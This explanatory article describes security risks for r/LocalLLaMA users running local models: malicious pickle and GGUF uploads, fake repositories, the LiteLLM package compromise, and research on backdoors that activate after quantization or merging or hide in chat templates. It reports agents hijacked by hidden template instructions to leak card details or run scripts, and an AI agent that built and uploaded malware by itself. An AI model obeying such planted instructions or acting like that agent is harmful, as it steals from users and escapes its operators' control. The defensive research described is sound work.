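# r/LocalLLaMA and the security risks of running AI models locally

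## The subreddit and the software its members use

r/LocalLLaMA is a community on the discussion site Reddit for people who run AI language models on their own computers. They use open-weight models: anyone can download the weights, the billions of numbers that a developer sets during training and that determine what the model writes. An open-weight model running on hardware the user controls is a local model. Running one keeps conversations away from companies such as OpenAI, but it also means installing large files and fairly new software from many sources, some of them anonymous. Four security risks come with the practice: malicious files among the uploaded models, altered copies of good models, model servers that their owners leave open to the internet, and hidden instructions that hijack a model connected to tools.

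The subreddit takes its name from LLaMA, a family of models that Meta first released on 24 February 2023. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied the community's posts from 10 March 2023 to the end of January 2025. Over that time, its focus broadened beyond LLaMA, and it became a general meeting place for anyone running open-weight models. By April 2025 it ranked among the largest 1% of subreddits. About 61,000 accounts had commented, belonging to casual users, enthusiasts and people who work in the industry. The proportions are unknown because 99% of users attach no description to their names. The community also has some standing outside Reddit. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that he trusted pretty much only two sources on how good a model is, and one was the comments section of r/LocalLLaMA.

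Members often run models locally to keep their data private from the companies that run cloud models. One member whom Lee and colleagues quote did not want to send code and documents to "some American company that's getting rich off my data". Another worked with therapists and needed patients' conversations to stay on local machines. Others wanted control and reliability, since a company can change a cloud model overnight; a former ChatGPT user complained that updates had broken established workflows "countless times". Running models locally can also save money, at least for people who already own the hardware. One member estimated that processing 8 billion tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word) used $20 of electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest cloud provider. Some members wanted models that refuse less, or liked to tinker. Lee and colleagues do not report protection from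 attackers as a motive.

### From original weights to a working agent

A download usually starts with the model's developer, who publishes the weights on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Alibaba, for instance, makes Qwen 3.6, one of four models on the front page of llama.cpp's official site. Llama.cpp is a free program for running models at home. At this point, how much the user has to trust the developer depends on the file format.

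For years, model weights were usually shared as pickle files, which contain instructions for rebuilding Python objects. Those instructions can include function calls, so loading a pickle file can run its author's code on the user's computer, and attackers have used this to spread malware through model files. A safetensors file instead contains an index giving the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. Loading it runs no code, although the user still has to trust the developer about how the model will behave.

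The original weights are often too big for a home computer. Developers commonly publish each weight as a 16-bit number, so a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes. Quantization shrinks the model by storing its weights at lower precision, and people also call the resulting file "a quantization" or "a quant". One simple 4-bit scheme in llama.cpp divides the weights into blocks of 32. It stores one 16-bit scale *s* for each block and replaces every weight *w* with a whole number *q* between −8 and 7, chosen so that *w* ≈ *s* × *q*. Each block then takes 16 + 32 × 4 = 144 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight, which reduces the 14 gigabytes to about 4. The rounding error can make the model's answers worse.

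This trick is a large part of why the hobby exists. Meta's own code for LLaMA was written for an expensive Nvidia graphics card. In March 2023, the programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp to run the same models, with 4-bit weights, on an ordinary processor and memory. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026), a study of llama.cpp, recounts this history. Woohyeuk Lee led both this study and the one of the subreddit.

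Volunteers make many of the quantizations. Lee and colleagues quote a comment directing a member to an uploader who takes requests. They also found that volunteers often posted these files without any standard test of quality, so users could not tell how far a 4-bit copy fell short of the original. Other members then pooled test results to fill the gap. Hobbyists also make merges, which are models that combine the weights of two or more others. The simplest merge is a weighted average, *w* = *αa* + (1 − *α*)*b* for each pair of matching weights *a* and *b*. It needs no training data or training run, so it can be done on a home computer. Users of either kind of file also have to trust the uploader to have made it from the models it names and to have added nothing. A cautious user can quantize a model at home instead, but must first download the full-size weights.

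The volunteer's file is usually in GGUF, the single-file format that llama.cpp reads. Ollama and LM Studio, two popular programs that depend on llama.cpp, read it too. Earlier formats kept changing and breaking people's set-ups, and members of the subreddit backed GGUF as a lasting fix. Besides the weights, a GGUF file holds the information a program needs to use them, commonly including a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the text the model reads and marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Few users have any reason to look at the template, so someone could hide unwanted instructions in it.

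The volunteer uploads the file to Hugging Face, so the user now relies on that company too. One member in the subreddit study would trust Hugging Face and GitHub, the site where programmers publish code, but not "a random torrent". The remark came up in an argument about regulation, where members feared that banning open models would push people towards worse sources. The preference is reasonable, but anyone with an account can upload to Hugging Face, so trusting the site is not the same as trusting the stranger who made a particular file.

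Hugging Face's role in this software has grown. Its engineers contributed the script that converts models from its site into GGUF and the feature that lets llama.cpp download directly from the site. In February 2026 it hired Gerganov and the core llama.cpp team. Lee and colleagues, writing about llama.cpp, worry mainly about who controls open AI, but the arrangement also matters for security because one company's checks and mistakes now affect users at several points.

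Next the user needs an inference server, a program that runs the model and answers requests over a network. llama.cpp can act as one, and so can Ollama, which keeps its own registry of models to download. Installing llama.cpp takes a single command that downloads a script from the official site and runs it immediately, so the user has to trust whoever controls the site. The user also has to trust the people who write the code, who are seldom the people who made the model. For the llama.cpp study, Lee and colleagues examined 7,681 accepted code changes up to March 2026. Across the 69 model families with at least five such changes, the companies and labs behind the models did 6.7% of the work, and the median owner had contributed nothing. Only seven companies had contributed at all, and Alibaba was not one of them. The project's core team did 34.4%, and community members of unknown affiliation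 did another 30.2%. One llama.cpp developer complained on r/LocalLLaMA of being "chronically understaffed". A server's privacy also depends on its settings, and many owners of Ollama servers have left them open to the whole internet.

The last step, which is optional, is to turn the model into an agent by connecting it to tools that let it read files, run commands or use the web. The developers of llama.cpp suggest starting the server, installing a plugin from Hugging Face's GitHub account and then launching Pi, a coding agent that detects the local model automatically. They promise that files and requests never leave the machine. But running the model locally does not protect against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or a file in a code project, and the model follows them against the user's wishes. Anyone who uses this setup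 is therefore trusting the plugin's developers and, to some degree, whoever wrote anything the agent opens.

### What researchers have recorded about security

Little is known about how members of r/LocalLLaMA deal with these risks. This section and the following ones are based on published studies, maintainers' statements and news reports, not on the subreddit's threads. They therefore cannot show how often members warn each other about a bad file, whether they check an uploader before downloading, or how they reacted to news of particular attacks.

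Lee and colleagues' study of the subreddit comes closest, but they were investigating what members mean by "open", why they adopt open models and how they solve problems together. They began with 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments, too many to read, so they used topic modelling, in which software turns each post into a list of numbers and groups posts whose numbers are similar. This gave 56 topics, and they judged 23 relevant. They also drew on the posts that fitted no topic, about 44% of the total. Within the chosen topics they took the posts with the most comments, dropped those about closed models, particular hardware or operating-system trouble, and coded the remaining discussions by hand. One researcher did all the coding and discussed it with the team.

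The paper gives two sizes for its sample. It reports an analysis of 134 posts (55 on openness and adoption, 79 on development) and 2,270 comments, but its description of the sample gives 124 posts and 14,813 comments. The second pair of figures averages 119 comments a post, so 14,813 looks like a count of everything posted under those threads, and 2,270 the number the researchers coded. The paper does not explain the difference of ten posts.

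An appendix lists two threads in the sample about file security, "GGUF security advisory" and "Dangers of malicious GGUF files". Both had enough discussion to be included in the sample, but the findings don't cover the subject, and the codebook has no theme for malware, unsafe files or server security. Its "risk" theme has 20 coded items, compared with 129 for privacy. The example of a high perceived risk is a complaint about companies that sell AI companionship and probably harvest their customers' data; the example of a low one is a member's doubt that language models lead to more scams. The closest thing to a security practice is a comment asking a developer to leave usage data collection off by default.

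The study's limited coverage of malware does not show that members are indifferent to it. The codebook focuses on openness and adoption, which leaves little room for malware, and selecting the most-discussed posts tends to exclude short warnings that draw few replies. The data also stop in January 2025, too early to show what members think of the agents they can run now.

Two other studies counted security problems, though among different people. *Impossible to hide secret* (Akhond, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) examined Reddit posts about AI coding editors such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot, written between January 2023 and March 2026. A language model picked out 3,801 candidates, and two of the researchers read them all and kept 446, from 29 subreddits. The paper names only a few of those subreddits. r/LocalLLaMA is not among those named, so it may or may not be in the sample. Of the 297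 posts about security, 28.3% described an editor deleting files or code without permission, and 2.7%, or about eight posts, mentioned prompt injection.

In the replies, 94 comments recommended switching to a local model, mostly to keep code away from outside companies. This is the same privacy argument made on r/LocalLLaMA, and it is a good answer to worries about data collection. Switching does much less to prevent deleted files, because an editor has the same permissions whichever model it uses. Akhond and colleagues trace seven of their ten categories of problem to the design of the editor, two to the model, and one to both. Their figures measure what people post about, so they could miss prompt injections that succeed without the victim noticing.

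The older comparison is with GitHub, where users report bugs and ask for help in public "issues". *Demystifying Issues, Causes and Solutions in LLM Open-Source Projects* (Cai, Liang and colleagues, 2024) sampled 994 closed issues, all opened before mid-December 2023, from 15 projects. These included Ollama and two other programs for running local models, gpt4all and text-generation-webui. The paper classed 35 issues (3.52%) as security, which overstates the number. The largest group, with 16 issues, concerned user permissions, and the example given is a user who lacked permission to download a file. Another security example is a crash in gpt4all, which the paper elsewhere attributes to a processor that lacked a feature the program needed.

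Only two of the 994 issues were about malware. Cai and colleagues describe one of them, from a text-generation-webui user whose Windows Defender had reported a backdoor (hidden behaviour planted by an attacker) in a file called pytorch_model.bin, the standard name for a file of model weights in pickle format. They do not say whether the warning was correct.

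## Malicious model uploads and compromised packages

Windows Defender's warning about pytorch_model.bin was at least plausible, because pickle files can contain function calls. Legitimate files use these calls to reassemble the model's weights. An attacker can instead insert a call that runs system commands, which Python will execute while loading the model. Model files made with PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, are usually archives with a pickle inside, so they carry the same risk. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default blocked calls to functions not needed to rebuild weights. Users of older versions are still exposed, as is anyone who turns this setting off.

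Safetensors removes this route, but a Hugging Face repository, the folder of files that an uploader publishes, can also contain Python code. Some developers include this code because their models have components that Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, lacks. If the user turns on an option called trust_remote_code, Transformers runs the Python files specified in the repository's configuration file before it reads any weights, so storing the weights as safetensors does not stop malicious code in those files from running.

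Leaving trust_remote_code off normally stops a model from running its own code when it is loaded, but for about half a year a flaw in Transformers let attackers bypass this protection. Pluto Security disclosed the flaw in June 2026. An attacker could put a malicious entry in a model's configuration file, and the ordinary loading command would run the attacker's code even with the option off, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026). The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x. Hugging Face had fixed it in March, but an article reposted on longform.social estimated that vulnerable versions still made up about a quarter of weekly installations.

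People who only run GGUF files in llama.cpp avoid both of these routes, because llama.cpp does not load pickles or run Python from a model's repository. The risk is greater for people who run the full-size weights in Python, perhaps to try a new model before anyone has converted it, and for people who make their own quantizations to avoid trusting a stranger's.

### Pickle files in 2024 and 2025

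JFrog, a software security company that was scanning every new model on Hugging Face several times a day, found a PyTorch file named goober2 that had been uploaded from a new account. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* (2024) is the main source on the case. Loading the file would open a reverse shell, a connection through which someone elsewhere can type commands on the victim's computer. Goober2 had disappeared by the time JFrog published. The company gives no dates for it and no download count, so the number of people who loaded it is unknown.

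The uploader may not have meant to steal from anyone. The connection went to an address on KREONET, a South Korean research network, and a near-identical file appeared soon afterwards with a warning not to download it. JFrog connected a decoy machine, stocked with fake passwords, to the attacker's server. Nobody sent it a command, and the connection dropped after a day. This fits a test better than a theft, although one day without commands is weak evidence. JFrog argues that researchers should not publish working attacks that connect to a real server, whatever their purpose. Users had also reported another model by the second uploader as dangerous, and Hugging Face blocked it after several reports. JFrog took the reports to mean that these users were victims, but they may have noticed the problem in time.

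At the time, Hugging Face labelled suspicious pickle files as unsafe but still let people download them. The label depended on a scanner called Picklescan, which checked files for functions on a list of dangerous ones. In January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models that Picklescan had not flagged, both of which would open a reverse shell. The scanner probably missed them because their maker had compressed them in the 7z format instead of PyTorch's usual ZIP. ReversingLabs named the technique "nullifAI".

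The pickles inside were also broken, which exposed a second weakness. Picklescan checked that a file was valid before searching it for dangerous functions, whereas Python carries out each instruction as it reaches it. To test this, ReversingLabs made a harmless pickle that wrote a text file to the disk, and Picklescan flagged it. They then inserted one faulty instruction just before the end. Picklescan now reported an error but no dangerous function, yet when they loaded the file, Python wrote the text file before stopping at the fault.

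These two models probably posed little danger to ordinary users. PyTorch's standard loading function cannot open a 7z archive, so a victim would have had to unpack the file and load the contents separately. ReversingLabs thought the models looked like a test of the method. The company reported them on 20 January. Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours and changed Picklescan to catch broken pickles. ReversingLabs does not say when the models were uploaded or how often they were downloaded.

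### Fake repositories in 2026

In 2026 attackers relied less on pickle files and more on imitation. In April OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. By 7 May a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter had reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. Its description copied OpenAI's almost word for word but told users to download the repository and run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies, Discord accounts and cryptocurrency wallets, and took screenshots. On Linux and macOS, it failed without any message. The attack therefore affected only Windows users who ran the script, since loading the model was not enough.

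The security company HiddenLayer noticed the fake and reported it to Hugging Face, which had removed it by the following morning. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository received about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, and considers both numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". The evidence is stronger for the likes, because 657 of the 667 accounts had names in one of two machine-made patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. If someone used fake accounts to produce the likes, they also had good reason to inflate the downloads, which push a repository up the trending list and make it look safe. The download count is therefore a poor guide to the number of victims, which could be anything from a handful to many thousands.

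HiddenLayer also found six repositories with nearly the same script, which a related account had uploaded on 24 April, about two weeks before HiddenLayer described them. They were much closer to what hobbyists look for. One was supposedly a GGUF quantization of Qwen 3.6, another a merge, and a third an "uncensored" model, meaning one that refuses fewer requests. They attracted far less attention than the fake OpenAI model.

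The next campaign targeted people with powerful graphics cards. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, a Russian news article, that Pluto Security found 31 repositories from seven accounts, most posing as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2 model. The most popular repository contained no model. The campaign began in September 2026 and was aimed at servers running Xinference and GPUStack, two programs for hosting models. The attack required victims to load a model with trust_remote_code switched on. The attacker's script then installed a cryptocurrency miner, hid it under the name of a Linux system process, and restarted it whenever somebody stopped it. Some versions also opened a reverse shell.

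Pluto discovered the first wave because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and the Chinese site ModelScope took down the accounts, and within days 19 more repositories appeared. The most popular one had 28,412 recorded downloads by 28 October. Hugging Face had blocked it when Antipov's article came out on 31 October, but a copy under another account was still available.

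Pluto warns that the download count is not a count of infections. One server can download the same model many times, and a person who leaves trust_remote_code off gets a useless file but does not run the miner. Still, the miner did run on some machines. The attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, and the researchers watched nine machines, apparently in one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator stepped in. The money is better evidence of harm than the download count, but it doesn't show how many victims there were either.

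On 24 November JFrog found a campaign that an AI agent had apparently built, uploaded and tested by itself. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's findings. The agent, ARTEX, was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and JFrog could not identify the person directing it. ARTEX published a fake version of a small Llama model that contained the same password-stealing code in two forms, as Python files for trust_remote_code and as pickles, with a further attack in the chat template. Default settings in current software would have blocked the pickles and the template, so most victims would have had to switch on trust_remote_code for the attack to work. The code copied passwords and access keys from the server it ran on and sent them to another Hugging Face repository, so the theft could easily look like normal traffic in a company's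 network monitoring.

Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine and published its own OpenAI key and database password, which is how JFrog learned that an agent had made it. Five hours later, the same account released a second model under a new name. It contained no weights or pickle files, and Hugging Face's scanners did not flag it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. Two were bait, nine were tests, and two were for collecting stolen data. JFrog found no sign that the attack had stolen anything from any outside user. The attack failed, but it shows how little work a new attempt now takes, because an agent can try one design, see it fail, and publish another the same afternoon.

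### What scanners find and what they miss

Security scans have found unsafe or suspicious issues in about 51,700 models, a few percent of those on Hugging Face. That figure is a poor guide to how many are malicious, because scanners flag anything that could run code. In 2024, JFrog counted around 100 models with harmful code after excluding false alarms. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, 95% of the models JFrog flagged used PyTorch, and the rest used TensorFlow Keras, another format that can run code when loaded. ReversingLabs wrote that Pickle was still widely used in early 2025, even though Hugging Face's documentation describes the danger in detail. By November 2026, Hugging Face had nearly 3.3 million public model repositories. Düzgün (2026) scanned all of them for *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, which focuses on GGUF files, and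 reported five malicious models.

Many of the flagged files are tests. JFrog writes that most of the "malicious" code it sees comes from researchers or from people seeking rewards for finding security flaws. One typical file opened the calculator on a Mac to show that it could run code. This is a good reason to distrust headlines based on the larger counts. The goober2 and nullifAI models were probably tests too, but the password thief in the fake Privacy Filter and the miners were not. Researchers at the security company Rapid7 have also found pickle files on Hugging Face that installed remote access trojans, programs that let an attacker control a computer from a distance.

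The misses matter more to someone about to download a model, who can easily mistake a clean result for approval. Hugging Face added JFrog's scanner to its checks in 2025 and also uses one from Protect AI. Neither caught the most popular fake Qwen2 model, because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and this was ordinary Python code that did something its victims did not want. In the Privacy Filter case, the script fetched its commands from a public text-sharing site, so the attacker could change the malware without touching the repository. A scan of the repository's files would not have included the program that did the stealing.

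Malicious pickle files also still get past scanners. In March 2026, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, by the independent researcher halaali198, described one that stayed up for three days and was downloaded 108 times. The attacker had saved it in an old TAR-based PyTorch format that PyTorch could open but the scanners could not. Every scanner result was either "No issue" or "Queued". A person could have spotted the fake from the file list, because the weights took up only 10.2 kilobytes, about 1/30,000 of what a real model of that design would need.

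### LiteLLM and LM Studio

All of these uploads came from strangers, whereas a compromised package carries malware under the name of a project the user already relies on. LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use models from many providers through one interface. On 24 March 2026, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of it to PyPI, the main site for Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that they were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. The maintainers believe the attacker got in through Trivy, a security scanner used in their release process.

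A victim only had to install or update LiteLLM during that time without specifying a version. Many would not have known they were installing it, because other packages install LiteLLM automatically. One of the two versions added a file that ran every time Python started, whether or not anyone used LiteLLM. The malware collected passwords, cloud access keys and SSH keys (used to log in to other computers) and sent them to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's.

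FutureSearch, a company that uses LiteLLM in its product, noticed the attack because of a bug in the malware. Without the bug, the theft could have gone on much longer. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), a plugin in the coding editor Cursor had pulled in the bad version. The malicious file started a new Python process, which triggered the file again, and the processes multiplied until the machine crashed. An engineer looked into the crash, and the company reported the package to PyPI.

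The same month, a malware detection in LM Studio turned out to be false. In the LiteLLM case, outsiders could check the evidence. The PyPI versions matched no release in the project's public code, and they sent data to an address the project did not own. An antivirus warning usually means only that part of a file resembles something harmful. That is a reason to stop using the program until its developers or the antivirus company investigate, but it does not prove an infection. The text-generation-webui user with the Defender warning also had reason to stop but no proof of infection.

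Users who had locked LiteLLM to an older version were safe from the attack, as were those running its official Docker image (a package of the program and everything it needs), which locked the version for them. But old versions can also be dangerous, as the flaw in Transformers showed. A sensible compromise is to wait a few days before installing ordinary updates and to install security fixes at once. This still depends on the download sites being secure, and Hugging Face itself was breached in July 2026. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that an attacker's AI agents uploaded a malicious dataset, exploited weaknesses in the system that processed it, and reached internal databases and service credentials. There was no sign that they had altered any public models.

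## Quantizations and merges from unknown uploaders

GGUF files avoid the pickle problem, but most people get them from volunteers they know only by username. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen et al., 2026) counted 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 Hugging Face repositories in April 2026.

In mid-2024 a user called frbackup asked on Hugging Face whether anyone had scanned a volunteer's copy of Llama 3.1 for viruses. The volunteer knew of no virus scanner for GGUF files and thought "the bigger concern" was opening the file with a trusted program, such as llama.cpp or LM Studio. frbackup already used llama.cpp and had tried a scanner for model files, but it treated the GGUF format as safe and skipped it. Somebody then suggested that Hugging Face did not scan large files. The volunteer advised frbackup to keep the program up to date and either download from someone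 trustworthy or convert the model at home.

Hugging Face checks only files under 2 GB for viruses, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), and many 4-bit models are larger than that. The programs that open GGUF files also have flaws. *Bleeding Llama*, for example, describes a GGUF file with false size information that makes Ollama leak the contents of its memory. But even a program with no flaws will open a GGUF file that has altered weights, hidden instructions in its chat template, or a virus added after the weights.

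### Weights that misbehave after quantization or merging

A dishonest volunteer can retrain a model before quantizing it. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated a less obvious attack, in which the volunteer is honest and the publisher of the original model causes the harm.

The attack works because rounding discards information. In the simple 4-bit scheme described earlier, if the scale is 0.1, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 3, and the program reads it back as 0.3. An attacker can therefore move a weight from 0.34 to 0.26 without changing the 4-bit file. One such change has little effect, but with billions of weights, an attacker can make two models that behave very differently and still round to the same file.

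The attacker first trains a model to misbehave and works out how far each weight can move without changing its quantized value. The attacker then retrains the model to behave well, keeping every weight within its range, and publishes the result. The published model passes tests at full precision, but quantizing it brings back the malicious behavior.

Earlier attacks of this kind worked only on simple schemes. The most popular GGUF formats, called k-quants, are harder to attack because llama.cpp adjusts the scale of each block of 16 or 32 weights to reduce the total error. Moving one weight can change the scale, and therefore how its neighbours are rounded, so exact ranges can't be calculated. Egashira and colleagues used approximate ranges instead. They froze the weights that most affect the scales, about a fifth of the total, and let each of the others move only towards its own rounded value.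 In the example above, a weight of 0.26 could move anywhere up to 0.30. Some weights still rounded differently afterwards, but too few to stop the attack from working.

They tested the attack on two small Qwen2.5 models and on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. One version of Llama was meant to write insecure code. At full precision, 99.9% of its code had no detectable security flaw, compared with 71.5% for the original model. After 4-bit quantization, the figure was 20.0%. Another version was meant to advertise, and it mentioned McDonald's in 0.6% of its answers before quantization and 86.9% after. A third refused 1.4% of harmless requests before quantization and 24.2% after. Scores on a standard test of general knowledge fell by only about one percentage point, so that test would not have revealed the attack.

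The attacker doesn't have to guess which format people will download. When Egashira and colleagues targeted nine k-quant formats at once, the attack worked in all of them, though less evenly, with the McDonald's rate ranging from 23.9% to 85.9%. They also tried to undo the safety training of four smaller models. These models gave harmful answers at most 14.7% of the time at full precision and at least 75% of the time after 4-bit quantization.

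These are laboratory results, and the paper reports no case among real users. *AGENTQ* (2026) extends the attack to agents. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes a simpler alternative that can work even when the user's quantized model is genuine. The attacker publishes only an adapter, a small add-on file that changes how a model behaves.

Merges carry a similar risk, since any of the merged models could come from an untrusted uploader. Averaging does weaken a backdoor. If an attacker adds a change *d* to a weight in one model, and someone averages that model equally with a clean one, only *d*/2 is left. BadMerging, a 2024 attack on image models, survived the merge by training the backdoor on blends of clean and poisoned outputs. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) did the same for language models, using particular words as the trigger.

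*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) points out that triggers give defenders something to look for. It presents an attack without a trigger, TrojanMerge, which produces models that are safe separately but lose their safety training when merged, so testing each model beforehand isn't enough. There seems to be no public report of any of these attacks on a real merge. The fake merge that HiddenLayer found in spring 2026 relied on a malicious script, not altered weights.

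### Hidden instructions in chat templates

Altering a chat template takes far less skill, because it is only text. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025), written for the security company Pillar Security, shows how to do it. The attacker adds a condition to the template in a normal GGUF file. If the user's latest message contains a chosen phrase, the template puts the attacker's instructions above everything else the model reads. The instructions never appear in the chat window. If the phrase is absent, the template produces the same text as the original, so testing without the phrase will not reveal the change.

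Fogel altered Microsoft's Phi-4-mini so that it added a malicious script whenever someone asked for a web page. At the time, Hugging Face displayed the template from only the first GGUF file in a repository, so an attacker could leave that template clean and alter the others. Fogel reported this in June 2025. Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability but a matter of how the site displayed templates. LM Studio replied that users were responsible for reviewing the models they downloaded, although its own download screen did not show templates.

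Fogel and colleagues then tested the attack on 18 models from seven families, asking each 500 factual questions. The trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instructions told the model to give plausible but wrong answers. With the trigger, average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, for example, answered that the capital of Australia was Sydney. Without the trigger, the altered template made almost no difference. The largest Llama followed the hidden instructions nearly every time, but a small Qwen3 model still got 68% of its answers right. Results were much the same in llama.cpp, Ollama and two other inference servers, which all run the template that comes with the file.

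The same trick is more dangerous with an agent. In one test, the researchers connected an altered Qwen3 model to browser-use, a program that lets a model operate a web browser, and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. The template was set to act when the words "Card Number" and "CVV" appeared on the page. In all four trials the agent sent the fake card details to the attacker's server, then completed the purchase normally. Across a larger set of simulated tasks, the attack succeeded 61% and 69% of the time on two models but only 19% on a third, which often ran out of room while reasoning or focused on the user's request. Defences against prompt injection from web pages and documents did not help, because they check outside material, and a template's instructions look like the user's own settings. One defence cut the attack's success rate on one model from 83% to 36%, but the agent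 then failed every legitimate task.

Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the altered models that the researchers uploaded, but for a while nobody could find an attacker using the method. *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson's survey for the software company Splunk, examined 156,838 GGUF models listed in January 2026. After filtering out duplicates, Hodgkinson read the roughly 50 templates that seemed worth inspecting, found nothing malicious, and called the risk "plausible but currently unexploited". That may have been too reassuring, because three months later Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates on the site, and the filtering could have removed something important. *Canary*, an audit from mid-2026, reported 24 malicious templates in 185,000 models, though some may have been researchers' tests, like the ones Fogel and colleagues uploaded.

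### The malicious GGUF files of November 2026

The clearest evidence of real attacks comes from Düzgün's scan of Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of the 3,273,389 public model repositories contained GGUF files. Five of these were malicious, or about one in 45,000. Together they had 2,428 downloads by the next day, though here too the number of victims is unknown.

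An account called Mir2k uploaded two of the five repositories, which accounted for 1,946 of the downloads. Both models contained a remote access trojan for Windows, placed after the weights. A GGUF file begins with a list of where each block of weights is, and llama.cpp and LM Studio read only those blocks, so they skip anything added after them. The safetensors loader refuses a file with extra data at the end. In one model, half a megabyte of filler followed the trojan, so a scanner that read only the end of the file would miss it. In the other, Mir2k had compressed the trojan, which removed the patterns that antivirus programs recognise.

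The trojan in the model file could not run by itself, so the attack also used the chat template. Mir2k uploaded the models on 22 and 24 November with clean templates and replaced the templates on the 26th. The new ones contained an instruction to begin every answer with a command. If the user copied the command into PowerShell, the Windows command line, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it. The trojan stole browser passwords, recorded keystrokes and the webcam, and mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle. Anyone who downloaded a model before the 26th had the trojan on disk but not the new template. Düzgün counted downloads only a day after the switch, so most of those counted could have been made before it.

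The other account, timdedid, targeted people running agents. It uploaded three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model. Whenever the user's message contained "What is", the template inserted a fake system message that told the agent to download a script and run it in a hidden window. This could work only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody has established what it did. The three repositories had 482 downloads in total and reached fewer people than Mir2k's, but this attack didn't need the user to copy anything.

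Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but that day KIberblick found one of timdedid's files still available from Ollama, with 173 downloads. Removing a model from a website also does not delete the copies people already have.

The reassuring figure of one in 45,000 covers only what the scan could detect. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that Düzgün checked 572,184 templates without running any models. The scan would have missed a backdoor in the weights, such as the one Egashira and colleagues built, and any malicious file that its uploader had deleted before 26 November.

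Someone looking for a new uncensored model also clearly faces a higher risk than someone downloading a popular quantization of Qwen, because all five repositories offered uncensored models. In July, Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models tagged as uncensored or with a similar term (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). Five in 6,500 is one in 1,300, but this comparison is very rough because the dates differ and not all of the 6,500 are GGUF files.

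### Which checks help

The usual precautions deal with different parts of the problem:

| Check | Altered weights | Altered template | Data after the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a known uploader | Less likely, unless the original is bad | Less likely | Less likely |
| Comparing checksums | No | No | No |
| Quantizing the original at home | Stops a volunteer's changes only | Stops a volunteer's changes only | Yes |
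| Inspecting the template | No | Mostly | No |

Choosing a known uploader would have been enough to avoid Mir2k, whose account was new and had 12 empty repositories named after models people were expecting, such as Qwen4-27B. KIberblick suggests using the developer's own GGUF file if one exists, and otherwise checking how long the uploader has been active and whether they explain how they made the file. Download counts and likes are no substitute for these checks. If the original model is bad, even the best volunteer will unknowingly pass it on.

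A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. It can show that a download is identical to a copy someone has already examined. KIberblick used one to identify the file on Ollama as malicious without downloading the model. But a malicious file also matches its own checksum, so a match alone does not show that a file is safe. Nor can a checksum show that a quantization was made from a particular original, because the two files are different. To check that, the user would have to repeat the quantization with the same software and settings, and would then no longer need the volunteer's copy.

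Quantizing a model at home removes the need to trust a volunteer's file. If the original is in safetensors, it also rules out extra data after the weights. It does not protect against Egashira and colleagues' attack, in which the user's own quantization would activate the backdoor. The template also comes from the original repository, so it is only as trustworthy as that repository. This matters most for uncensored models, where the "original" is often another stranger's work.

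The best way to check a template is to compare the one inside the GGUF file with the developer's, line by line. Fogel and colleagues published a tool that does this. Someone still has to read the differences, many of which will be innocent because people often customise templates. Automatic scanners that look for suspicious patterns are easier to fool, since an attacker can encode the trigger phrase. A user can also start llama.cpp with a separate template they have already checked, which it will use instead of the one in the file. Düzgün's scanner, gguf-radar, looks for bad templates and extra data, and can rebuild a file without them. KIberblick had not tested the scanner and recommended reading its code before using it, as it was only two days old.

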